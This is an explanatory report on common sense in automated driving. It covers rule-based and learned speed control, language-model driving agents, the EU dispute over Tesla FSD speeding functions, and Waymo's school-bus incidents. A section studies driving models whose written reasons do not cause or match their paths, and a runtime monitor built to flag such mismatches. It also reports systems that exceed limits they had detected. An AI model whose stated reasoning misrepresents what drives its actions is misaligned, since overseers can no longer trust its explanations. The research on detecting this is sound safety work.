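| Pedestrians in view | Shared space | Regular road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2 | 14.7 km/h | 20.0 km/h |
| 3–5 | 13.0 km/h | 19.7 km/h |
| 6–8 | 11.1 km/h | 18.2 km/h |
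| 9 or more | 8.5 km/h | 18.8 km/h |

The driver slowed considerably as the number of pedestrians rose on streets where people and vehicles shared space, but the number made little difference on regular roads, where pedestrians mostly kept to the pavement. The right response to nine pedestrians therefore depends on the kind of street.

The third layer converts a person's distance from the path into a distance along it. With a scaling factor of 3, somebody 3 metres to the side counts as 9 metres ahead. If the designer wants at least two seconds before the vehicle could reach that point, the speed cap is 4.5 m/s, or about 16 km/h. A higher factor raises the cap and makes the vehicle less cautious.

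Jiang and colleagues ran the controller on recorded drives and compared its speeds with the driver's. The controller's speeds followed the same general trend but were lower, especially in shared spaces. This is partly by design, because the controller treats the driver's average speed as a maximum and reduces it further when someone is close. The controller never drove the vehicle, and the researchers did not implement the legal layer. They also did not ask pedestrians whether the speeds felt safe, although the controller was designed to achieve that. On the school street, the campus figures would give 20 km/h at 3:20, which sounds about right, but they would give the same speed at midnight.

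### Commonsense logic

*AUTO-DISCERN* models common sense as defaults and exceptions, written in answer set programming, a form of logic programming. The system has 35 driving rules. For example, it changes lanes by default to get around an obstacle, except when the next lane is not clear. It takes a list of facts about the scene, finds the actions that the defaults support, and discards any that an exception blocks. It can then print the chain of rules behind its choice.

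One of AUTO-DISCERN's checks deals with misread speed limit signs. A small piece of tape can cause an image classifier to read a 35 mph limit as 85. AUTO-DISCERN stores a reasonable maximum speed for each kind of place and uses the lower of that maximum and the limit read from the sign. If the stored maximum for a city street is 45 mph, the vehicle is limited to 45 instead of 85. This reduces the danger but does not recover the true limit, and the check would miss a 35 misread as 45. Given a timetable, the same check could impose a stored maximum of 20 km/h outside the school before the bell.

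*AUTO-DISCERN* claims that the system will always decide correctly if its rules and inputs are correct, but meeting that condition is most of the difficulty. The evaluation used recorded street scenes that people had labelled by hand, so it did not test what happens when perception fails. The program never controlled a vehicle. In city scenes, a decision took 0.41 seconds on average and up to 0.87. The plan was to analyse one image per second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time.

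*Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020) uses answer set programming to track road users who disappear from view. When a cyclist vanishes behind a car, the system uses abduction, which means it looks for the explanation that best fits what the camera has recorded. It concludes that the car is hiding the cyclist, who should reappear once the car has passed. Bhatt told Automotive Testing Technology International that this understanding of events is essential for vehicles to cope with traffic, and the method can also help explain a decision such as sudden braking. The researchers evaluated it on standard video datasets. As *AUTO-DISCERN* points out, the method interprets the scene but does not choose a driving action. It also starts from a cyclist the camera has already seen, unlike the children inside the school.

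Because writing everyday knowledge by hand is laborious, researchers looked for other sources. *Planning Automated Driving with Accident Experience Referencing and Common-sense Inferencing* proposed a concept for a future planner that would combine a language model trained on commonsense facts with 1.6 million American crash records from 1975 to 2018. Crash records alone cannot show how often the same situation ended safely.

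Researchers now use general-purpose language models to write driving rules. In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (August 2026), Azarafza, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to generate more than a thousand rules, then kept about 100 that the CARLA driving simulator could support. These include rules to reduce speed in heavy rain and when the vehicle cannot observe cross traffic. Claude produces the rules in advance because a language model in direct control might respond too slowly or invent facts. During the drive, ordinary software checks the conditions, and a safety module can override the other parts of the system.

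The rule about unseen cross traffic is close to the one needed on the school street. But the study's figures are for a different part of the system, a learned controller that steers through bends. The controller's median lane error was about 20% lower after three rounds of advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on how to reward the controller during training. Azarafza and colleagues did not compare driving with and without the 100 rules, so the study does not show whether the rules improved anything.

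### Learning from recorded drivers

In imitation learning, engineers train a model to reproduce what recorded drivers did. An end-to-end system extends this to most of the driving task, with a model that turns camera images directly into a path or steering and speed commands. Waymo's ChauffeurNet (2019) was an early imitation-learning planner, trained on human driving with artificial disturbances added.

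A common training method is to minimise the average squared difference between the model's output and the recording. For speed, that means choosing v to make

average of (v − recorded speed)²

as small as possible. The answer is the mean recorded speed. For the twenty cars in the evening survey outside the school, this is a little under 39 km/h. A model trained only on those cars, with nothing to distinguish one drive from another, would pass the school at nearly 39. It would learn the local speed norm and the violation together, because the formula contains no reference to the limit of 30.

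With more varied recordings, the model could also learn from drivers to slow for cues that no engineer had listed, such as parents' cars parked with two wheels on the kerb. However, the method copies drivers' bad habits as well as their good ones.

Developers can penalize the bad habits. In *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note that people do not always obey traffic law. They define an area in which each road user has right of way and measure how often the automated vehicle intrudes on another's area. The system then learns by trial and error, using a reward that accounts for those intrusions. They report that in CARLA, the smallest time gap to other vehicles rose by 41.8% and average speed by 2.5%. They did not test the system on a road. Developers can also filter the learned plan through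 written rules such as RSS.

Driessen, Siebinga and colleagues (2024), in *How AI from Automated Driving Systems Can Contribute to the Assessment of Human Driving Behavior*, give a small example of what a learned model infers from a scene. They used openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system whose neural network estimates a suitable speed from the whole camera view. They ran it on recordings of one of the researchers driving three scenarios in a simulator. When the driver headed for two stationary buses and braked at the last moment, openpilot's suggested speed fell well before he reacted. In another scenario, a bus came out from behind a high wall at a junction, and the suggested speed fell only once the bus was visible, at about the same time as the driver braked.

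Driessen and colleagues treat the hidden bus as unforeseeable, which suits their aim of distinguishing reckless braking from necessary braking. A careful driver might still have slowed for a junction with a blocked view. In all three scenarios, openpilot at first suggested going faster than the driver, who was aiming for 50 km/h. Three simulated drives are weak evidence, but the last one resembles the school street, where the danger is also out of sight.

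### Driving models that use language

Since about 2023, researchers have been connecting driving models to language models, hoping that knowledge learned from text will help where driving data are scarce. A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text, and a vision-language-action model also produces a driving path or commands. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, for example, takes camera images and the vehicle's recent motion, writes a sentence such as "slow down for the red traffic light ahead", and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

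Temporary speed limits at roadworks are often missing from digital maps. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera system that detects work zones. An object detector looks for cones, workers and signs. When it finds enough evidence, a vision-language model scores how well the whole image matches the phrase "active construction site". The system smooths the combined score over time and uses separate thresholds for entering and leaving a work zone.

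On 490 recorded sequences, the system detected 96.5% of the work zones, but nearly a third of its detections were false alarms. In about 35 minutes of the team's own driving recordings, it recognised 21 of 39 speed-limit signs and raised one false alarm. It never read a wrong number, and most of its misses came in poor visibility. The system does not control a vehicle. It reports a limit only when it has detected a sign, which keeps it from inventing limits but also from making the kind of inference that the school street requires.

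The British company Wayve tested LINGO-2, a vision-language-action model, on public roads in 2024, according to *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026). The paper's own experiment used general-purpose models that probably had no special training in driving. Each model received images from a Toyota Corolla in a car park and sent steering and speed commands directly to the car, while a safety driver kept a foot over the brake. The course was a 127-metre lane marked by cones, and commanded speeds could not exceed 3.5 m/s (about 13 km/h).

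| Model | Best progress in up to three attempts | Median delay before a driving command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% (second attempt) | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | 11% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 5.4 s |

Astra took 4 minutes 44 seconds to reach the finish area, while a person would take well under a minute. Finishing at all was still notable for a general-purpose model. Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn, most often because the model misjudged which side of a line of cones was the lane. Each model had only one series of attempts, and the car's limited steering made mistakes hard to correct. The results therefore show that such driving is possible, but they do not reliably rank the models.

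The experiment also showed that Grok could describe a mistake without correcting it. After two failures, it correctly wrote that each new command had to be sent before the last one ran out, but in the next attempt, all of its commands arrived after the car had stopped.

### Does the stated reason steer the car?

If a driving model writes "slowing because school is about to end", that sentence explains the car's path only if it affected the path. The model might have produced a suitable sentence and a suitable path separately from the same images.

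Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on four models with recorded driving scenes. They kept the images the same but changed the meaning of the model's written reason, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had the model generate a new path. Since any change of wording might have some effect, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

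In Alpamayo 1.5, changing the stated decision moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did. This was the strongest result for any change of meaning, and about 19% of the 3.28-metre shift caused by blanking the cameras. In AutoVLA, another of the models, deleting the reason moved the path more than twice as far as changing the decision did, which suggests the model depended more on the presence of text than on its meaning.

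The researchers then compared the unedited reasons with the paths. When AutoVLA's text said left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155, about what chance would give. So AutoVLA's text usually described the path but had little influence on it, while Alpamayo's text had more influence but was a poor guide to direction.

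These numbers warrant caution. Blanking the cameras is such a drastic change that 19% of its effect may not be trivial. The edited reasons also contradicted the images, and a good driving model perhaps should ignore an instruction to speed up towards a pedestrian. The direction test may also be too strict, because on a road that bends right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it started.

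Other researchers have found a closer connection between a model's stated reasoning and its actions. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) cites a simulator study in which Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning shaped its actions, but the reasoning of a third model, ORION, did not. It also cites a finding that when disturbed sensor data changed the stated reason of an earlier Alpamayo model, its path deviated 5.3 times as much as when the reason stayed the same. The second finding is weaker evidence of cause, because a serious disturbance could change both the reason and the path. Together with Manalu and colleagues' results, these studies suggest that stated reasoning has some influence on what some models do, but not enough for an investigator to accept it as the cause of a manoeuvre.

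One remedy is to change where the training examples come from. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) uses a rule-based planner to choose the path and derives the written reason from the planner's record of constraints, safety checks and scores, so the reasons in the training data are the ones that determined the motion. The trained model could still learn to produce the path and the reason separately, and the planner's record cannot include a reason that its designers left out, such as the bell.

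Yu and colleagues propose checking the reason while the vehicle drives. They collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 running in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives, and judged them by hand. A third of the reasons were unreliable, mostly because they mentioned something the images did not support. Among the 100 reliable reasons, 26 had a path that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74.

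A mismatch between the reason and the path can therefore serve as a warning even if the reason did not cause the path. The researchers' best automatic monitor, which measures the path relative to the lane, caught most of the unsafe mismatches but raised many false alarms. The monitor cannot detect a bad decision when the path matches it. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the percentages do not describe everyday driving.

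### Plausible mistakes, delay and rare events

A reason or rule can sound sensible and still be wrong. Alpamayo 1.5's reasons for following the car ahead were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but its reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. Some of the rules in Azarafza and colleagues' simulator trigger an emergency stop when the vehicle is following another too closely. On a busy road, that could cause a crash with the car behind. GPT-5.2's first changes to the steering rewards seemed reasonable, but its own later review found that the retrained controller no longer completed any episodes successfully. Working offline gave the researchers a chance to find the problem and revise the rewards before anything drove on a road.

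Astra's median delay before a driving command is 4.9 seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h would travel 54 metres. Models built for driving are much faster. *FlashDrive* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5 normally takes 717 milliseconds to produce a path on a single high-end graphics processor, during which the same car would travel 8 metres. *FlashDrive* cuts the delay to 151 milliseconds, or less than 2 metres of travel, with little loss of accuracy, partly by reusing calculations from earlier video frames. *RT-VLA* (2026) trains a faster model to imitate a slower one. In a simulated exit from a parking space, the slower model could not find a safe way into traffic in time, while the faster one responded sooner.

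*TacitVLA* (2026) lets the vehicle act without waiting for its written reasoning. In tests that included driving data, it performed as well as a version that waited, with up to 3.4 times less delay. But the current reasoning cannot have caused the current action if the part that chooses the path never uses it, so this approach gives up the explanation that made written reasoning attractive.

Rare events are the hardest problem because a model has few examples to learn from and developers have few to test it with. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, concludes that general-purpose models do not fully capture rare, high-stakes cases and calls for models dedicated to driving. Supporters of general-purpose models can answer that general knowledge is most useful where driving data run out, and Astra's lap of the car park offers some support for that. The same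 experiment also showed the limits of such knowledge, because Sol's text relied on the plausible but false assumption that the colours of the cones marked the two sides of the lane.

The school bell is a familiar event, but it may be rare in the data because few recorded drives will pass a given school in the ten minutes before it. A language model has probably learned from text that children leave school in the afternoon. If a developer added "3:20 on a school day" to the instructions that accompany the camera images, the model might well write that it should slow down. To check whether this knowledge affects the planned driving, the developer could adapt Manalu and colleagues' method by keeping the images the same, changing "a school day" to "a Sunday", and seeing whether the planned speed changes.

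## Posted limit or speed of traffic: the dispute over automated speeding

An automated car that passes a school at the posted limit of 30 km/h will soon have a queue behind it if most drivers on the street want to do 40. Its engineers have to decide whether it should keep to the limit or keep up with traffic. European regulators faced the same question in 2026, when Tesla sought approval for driver assistance that could exceed the speed limit. Tesla sold the product as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

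The dispute concerns two functions. Speed Offset lets the driver set a margin above the detected speed limit, originally up to 50%. According to Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), the car adapts its speed to the situation and may exceed the limit as it does so, rather than holding the higher speed all the time as it would under cruise control. Contextual Max Speed automatically adjusts the car's maximum speed to its surroundings, which can include the speed of other cars.

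Supporters of letting an automated car exceed the limit argue that driving slower than traffic adds risk, that the usual local speed is evidence of a safe speed, and that a driver who remains responsible may choose how far over the limit to go. Tesla has made a version of the first argument, telling regulators that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic that is exceeding it. A driver writing for Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, agrees that nobody wants a robot to do exactly 50 when everyone else is doing 60.

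Traficom also reports a narrower justification, that the car sometimes misreads the limit and might then drive too slowly without a margin. But when the car reads too high a limit, the margin makes the error worse. If it reads 50 on a street with a limit of 30, a 50% margin allows it to drive at 75.

### Solomon's curve

The usual evidence that slow cars are dangerous is a 1964 study by David Solomon of the US Bureau of Public Roads. He compared the speeds recorded for about 10,000 drivers who had crashed on main rural highways with the speeds of ordinary traffic on the same roads. Crash rates formed a U-shaped curve when plotted against the difference from the average speed. Drivers at or slightly above the average crashed least, while much slower and much faster drivers crashed more. Taken literally, the curve would favour keeping up with traffic even when it is speeding past a school.

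A plausible reason for the left side of the U is that faster cars keep catching up with slow ones. Suppose 300 cars an hour use the school street in one direction at 40 km/h, which puts them about 133 metres apart. They gain on a car doing 30 km/h at 10 km/h, so another one catches up every 48 seconds. Each time, the driver behind might run into the slower car or overtake recklessly, but the low closing speed leaves plenty of time to react. The danger is much more serious when one car does 70 km/h on a motorway where the rest do 120, because the closing speed is 50 km/h.

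Later researchers doubted that slow driving caused most of the crashes on that side of the curve. Solomon had to rely on police reports and drivers' own estimates for speeds before a crash, and errors in these estimates can produce a U-shaped curve where none exists. Very few ordinary drivers travel 30 km/h below the average, so if police wrongly record even a handful of crashed cars at that speed, its crash rate will look far higher than it is. Many of the slow cars that crashed had been slowing to turn. When West and Dunn (1971) left turning vehicles out of a similar analysis, much of the extra risk at low speeds disappeared.

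In Adelaide, Kloeden and colleagues (1997) worked out the speeds of 151 crashed cars from physical evidence rather than drivers' estimates. They compared these with the speeds of cars passing the same places at the same time of day. On roads with a limit of 60 km/h, the risk of a crash that injured someone roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above the limit. Cars travelling below 60 had no significantly higher risk than cars travelling at 60. Slow cars may still contribute to other cars' crashes, for example when an impatient driver overtakes one and hits somebody else.

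The Google car that Californian police stopped was driving far below the limit, so it is also a poor counterexample in the European dispute, which is about a car driving at the limit. The claim about slow cars is credible for fast roads with large differences in speed. It gives little support for driving at 40 past a school, where smoother traffic benefits people in cars while pedestrians face the most risk.

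### Nilsson's power model

The claim about the local speed norm has a respectable precedent in the practice of setting limits near the 85th-percentile speed. If the speed most drivers choose were already about as safe as the road allows, slowing traffic would save few lives.

Göran Nilsson, a Swedish road-safety researcher, studied what happened to crashes when changes in Swedish speed limits altered the speed of traffic. His power model relates the two:

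fatal crashes after / fatal crashes before = (mean speed after / mean speed before)⁴

The exponent is 3 for fatal and serious-injury crashes together and 2 for all crashes that injure anyone. The table gives the number of crashes after a change in mean speed as a multiple of the number before.

| Change in mean speed | All injury crashes | Fatal and serious crashes | Fatal crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
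| 10% lower | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 10% higher | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 50% higher | 2.25 | 3.38 | 5.06 |

In this model, deaths keep falling as traffic slows below the speed drivers usually choose. That speed is therefore better evidence of how drivers weigh saving time against danger than of what is safe.

The power model applies to the average speed of all traffic on a road, so it does not mean that one driver who sets a 50% margin becomes five times as likely to kill someone. Nilsson's evidence also came from much smaller speed changes, so the 50% row is an extrapolation. The effect seems to be weaker in towns. Elvik (2009) pooled later studies and estimated an exponent of about 2.6 for fatal crashes on urban and residential roads, with wide uncertainty. With that exponent, a 10% increase in speed multiplies fatal crashes by 1.28, and a 50% increase multiplies them by 2.9.

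The model is more useful for estimating the effect of many cars. Suppose traffic on a street averages 40 km/h, and one driver in ten switches to a car that drives at 30. If nobody else changes speed, the average falls to 39. The model predicts about 10% fewer fatal crashes with an exponent of 4, or about 6% fewer with 2.6. The benefit could be larger on a single-lane street, where the cars behind have to slow down too. The estimate leaves out any danger from a wider spread of speeds, the effect Solomon thought he had found. Cars that match the speed of traffic don't provide this benefit, and they add to the fast traffic that other cars will match.

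### Whether the driver corrects the speed

According to InsideEVs, Tesla holds that the human driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time. Some governments accept this. In a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, an Estonian official said that speeding remained a concern but that Estonia had allowed the system because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility. Denmark's road authority said drivers are fully responsible for obeying the limit.

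The best argument for this view may be that Speed Offset lets drivers do nothing they couldn't do already. Traficom points out that anyone can exceed the limit in any car, including with cruise control. A driver who sets cruise control to 40 past the school is breaking the law, but nobody proposes withdrawing her car's approval.

Responsibility determines whom to blame after a crash, but it prevents crashes only if the driver notices that the car is going too fast and slows it down. The earlier evidence on speed perception gives some reason to doubt that drivers will do this, because people judge their speed partly from the surroundings and seldom suffer any consequence when they get it wrong. A driver who has deliberately set a margin of 50% may also see nothing to correct when the car passes the school at 45, because the system is doing what she asked.

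In 2021, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reported on 40 drivers in the Boston area who used simpler driver-assistance systems. On motorways, they were 24% more likely to exceed the limit when using adaptive cruise control or lane centring than when driving by hand. Drivers choose when to turn these systems on, so the difference may partly reflect the conditions. Still, it suggests that supervising drivers do not reliably bring the speed back down to the limit.

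A driver can pass all of Tesla's driver-monitoring checks without noticing her speed. According to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether her hands are free to take the wheel. These checks are valuable because drivers' attention can lapse while they supervise the system. Speeding is very common in Finland, and Traficom expects that it may be very common with the system too.

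In the United States, drivers using Tesla's FSD can no longer set an exact margin over the speed limit. Electrek's writer says that version 14, released in October 2025, replaced that setting with fixed profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Sloth drives below the limit. The writer usually keeps to Standard, but he misses setting the margin himself. This weakens the argument from responsibility, because the driver is still responsible for the speed but chooses only a general style of driving, and Tesla's software determines how much speeding that involves.

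The newspaper columnist Magid writes in *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* that federal regulators have been looking into Tesla's Mad Max driving profile. He says the profile ignores speed limits and reportedly drives at up to 85 mph (137 km/h) while weaving between lanes, though he had deliberately not tried it himself. An inquiry does not establish that the profile is unsafe or unlawful.

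The American and European systems are also regulated differently. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards, whereas European authorities must approve them in advance. Tesla does not offer the American profiles in Europe, and RDW warns that the two versions of FSD are not comparable. Therefore, neither American complaints about Mad Max nor favourable American safety statistics are reliable evidence about the European version.

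Whatever its merits for private cars, the argument from responsibility does not apply to a robotaxi, which has no driver on board to choose a margin over the speed limit or correct the speed.

### The Dutch approval

RDW approved FSD for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of testing. It used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval rules, which allows new technology that does not meet existing requirements if the applicant shows that it is at least as safe. Such an approval is provisional. Other EU countries may recognise it individually, but it becomes valid throughout the EU only if the European Commission authorises it after a vote by national representatives in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles.

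RDW gave more detail in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* in June. It had carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, and the assessment included data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD. It had also compared test vehicles using FSD with recent Teslas that did not have it. In April, RDW had called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, but in June it claimed only that the system was at least as safe.

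RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", but did not define "relevant". Dutch roads have very roughly one death per 200 million kilometres driven, so ordinary driving over 24 million kilometres would produce about 0.1 deaths on average. The absence of a fatal crash over that distance is some evidence against gross failures, but it cannot show whether a speed margin raises the risk.

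Tesla's own *Article 39* dashboard separates crash rates by type of road and by whether FSD was driving, but Tesla acknowledges that the fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. If drivers use FSD mostly on easy journeys, its crash rate will make it look safer than it is. Even a sound comparison between FSD and manual driving would not settle the dispute over speed, because FSD could be safer than a human driver and safer still without its margin over the posted limit.

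The first known objection came soon after the approval. In a letter of 30 April, reported by Claims Journal, the Swedish Transport Administration told the EU committee that systematic speeding by automated systems could undermine the law and the expected safety benefits. It wanted Tesla to remove the function and recommended a vote against the system otherwise. The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body that represents Sweden on the committee, had also raised concerns with Tesla and RDW, but said it was still working out the country's position.

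Traficom's assessment in June was more favourable. It was positive overall, and Traficom thought the system often made safer decisions than a human driver. But the agency was checking whether the approval had taken enough account of drivers who choose an exceptionally high speed for the conditions. A learned system may find such drivers hard to handle if its training did not include them. Traficom was also examining how the system overtakes on Finland's winding two-way roads, where bends and hills can hide oncoming traffic. The margin matters there too, because a higher speed leaves less time to abandon a manoeuvre.

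### UN Regulation 171

The legal argument depended on UN Regulation 171, the international rules for driver assistance that controls both steering and speed. Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* quotes point 5.3.7.4.9, which bars a system from letting the driver set a default offset that would raise the maximum speed above the limit the system has determined. Speed Offset appears to let drivers set such an offset.

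On 29 September, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, published a position paper urging the EU to reject both speed functions. It did not ask for a ban on the whole system. According to Mannes, in *Un groupe de sécurité exhorte l'UE à rejeter le système FSD*, the ETSC argued that Tesla had not sought an exemption for exceeding the limit and that the exemptions in the Dutch approval did not cover it. If so, showing that Speed Offset is safe would not help Tesla, because it would not have used the exemption procedure for that function.

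ETSC's press release, *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), alleges a breach only by Speed Offset, not by Contextual Max Speed. Auto.cz confirms that the paper reached no equally clear conclusion about whether the contextual function breaches Regulation 171. Traficom describes the contextual setting as a departure from current legislation, but Article 39 exists to allow such departures.

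ETSC objects to Contextual Max Speed on principle. It accepts that road layout, markings and infrastructure can help a car work out the limit, but rejects the speed of surrounding traffic as a guide. In a statement quoted in Europa Press' *Grupo de seguridad de la UE pide retrasar la votación* (2026), it argued that the function treats other drivers' violations as justification for the car's own.

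How strong this objection is depends on when the car uses the speed of surrounding traffic. Traficom says the function adapts to other vehicles when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. On that description, traffic speed fills in missing information, and there would be no reason for a car that had clearly detected the 30 km/h sign outside the school to drive at 40. Claims Journal says only that the function adjusts to traffic flow, which could also mean exceeding a limit the car has clearly detected.

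Traffic speed is poor evidence even for filling in a missing speed limit. On the matched streets in Milan, 85th-percentile speeds differed by only about 3 km/h between limits of 30 and 50 km/h, so a car that measured traffic at 40 km/h there could hardly tell which limit applied. On a motorway, the car could at least use traffic speed to rule out a limit of 30 or 50 km/h.

### The Belgian road test

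Neither function explains the speeding found in a Belgian road test. The organisation johanna.be tested FSD in the summer and reported in September that the car exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h zones, with an average of 44 km/h. According to Europa Press, the system repeatedly recognised 30 km/h signs but did not follow them. It also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on cycle lanes, which is illegal in Belgium.

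ETSC itself pointed out that the testers had used neither Speed Offset nor Contextual Max Speed, so the results do not show what those functions do, and limiting them would not necessarily fix the fault. A system that recognises a sign and then drives past it at 44 km/h has failed to apply the limit it detected. Learning from drivers who exceed 30 km/h limits could cause this, as could an error in how the system decides where a zone begins or ends, and the test does not show which explanation is correct.

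It bears on the claim that the driver will correct the speed, because with no margin selected, a driver could reasonably expect the car to keep to the limit and might check the speedometer less often. The results predate Tesla's autumn changes, so they do not describe the latest version.

### From 50% to 10%

The committee met on 6 October but did not vote. That day, Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced an agreement with Tesla to limit the margin to 10% and promised to support rapid approval across Europe. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that Germany had also objected to the name "Full Self-Driving" as somewhat misleading.

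RDW confirmed on 3 November that it had approved the changes. The margin is now capped at 10% and resets to zero each time the driver starts the car. The system's other speed functions are off by default, though RDW did not name them. RDW described the changes as minor, found no unwanted effects on how the car drives, and kept the approval in force. The update was to reach cars over the internet.

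The next table shows how fast a car that started at the maximum speed would still be moving at the point where a car that started at the limit would have stopped. Like the earlier stopping-distance examples, it assumes a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 m/s².

| Posted limit | Maximum with 50% margin | Speed remaining | Maximum with 10% margin | Speed remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
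| 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 43 km/h | 33 km/h | 18 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 66 km/h | 55 km/h | 28 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 150 km/h | 123 km/h | 110 km/h | 51 km/h |

The smaller margin removes most of the added danger, but a car at 33 km/h would still hit a child at 18 km/h where a car at 30 km/h would have stopped just short. Whether the function makes the street more dangerous overall depends on how the same people would otherwise drive. Letting the car do 33 km/h slows down a driver who used to pass the school manually at 40, but speeds up one who used to keep to 30.

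The cut also undermines the original reasons for having a margin. Matching traffic at 40 on the school street would take a margin of 33%, so a car limited to 10% would still be slower than most of the others. If the car misread an 80 km/h limit as 50, a 10% margin would raise its speed only to 55. The margin is more useful on fast roads, where the argument for matching traffic is strongest. On a road with a limit of 100, 10% may be enough to keep pace with much of the traffic, as Tesla wanted.

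Reducing the margin alone does not answer ETSC's legal objection, because a ban on setting an offset above the limit covers a 10% offset as well as a 50% one. The reset might matter more, because Regulation 171 refers to a default offset, and Tesla could argue that a margin the driver has to choose again on every trip is not a default. ETSC could reply that the chosen margin still applies automatically to every new limit until the car stops. The quoted wording does not clearly settle the point.

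### The vote in Brussels

Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November, a week after RDW confirmed the changes, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). Italy has also begun a rollout. Cyprus Mail's *EU delays meeting on Tesla’s assisted self-driving system* (2026), a Reuters report, reports that nearly a dozen countries had followed the Dutch and that the committee's next meeting had moved from 1 to 15 December. According to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*, the draft agenda lists the Dutch request "with possible vote", the first time an agenda had explicitly provided for one.

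Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany supports it, while France has said it will not authorise the system as it stands. Sweden's road administration had asked Tesla to remove the ability to speed, and a 10% margin does not meet that condition. The committee had still not voted by early December.

If the system is rejected, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it will end too, according to the Danish road authority. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that if the system is approved, the Commission would have to propose changes to Regulation 171 to accommodate the technology. Traficom expects that process to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the technology the exemption covers. If the changes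 included a speed margin, other companies could also sell cars that let a driver choose 33 km/h outside the school.

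## Driverless cars in situations their rules did not foresee

Unlike a car with driver assistance, a Waymo robotaxi has nobody on board to correct it, so its software must handle every situation itself or send a question to a person elsewhere. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 American metropolitan areas. Regulators' files and the company's accounts describe several situations there that its cars handled badly. In some, the software did not recognise what was happening, while in others it lacked the relevant exception to a rule or gave one duty too much weight relative to another.

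### The school bus in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes one such case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right lane of an undivided road to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped.

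An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan. A fourth vehicle went past before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove on while the stop arms were still out. A fifth passenger vehicle followed it, and nobody crashed.

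Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's, so the case is little evidence that people are better at this. Waymo's software recognised enough to stop, and was right to stop, but the person whose job was to help it with recognition then made an error of judgement. The NTSB has not yet determined why.

Engineers have to decide how much such an answer should count. Suppose the software is 95% sure from its own cameras that the bus is loading, and remote assistants get this kind of question wrong 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the bus is still loading is

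0.95 × 0.02 / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

If the software was initially only 50% sure, the probability is 2%. These inputs are invented, but even 2% is a lot when waiting takes about a minute and a mistake could kill a child. A more cautious design would let a remote assistant hold the car back at any time, but would require more than a single "No" before the car could pass a bus it had already stopped for.

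A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its cars because a different fault led them to pass school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, describes that fault. Waymo's software is designed to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Cars that had stopped for a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove off to clear the way.

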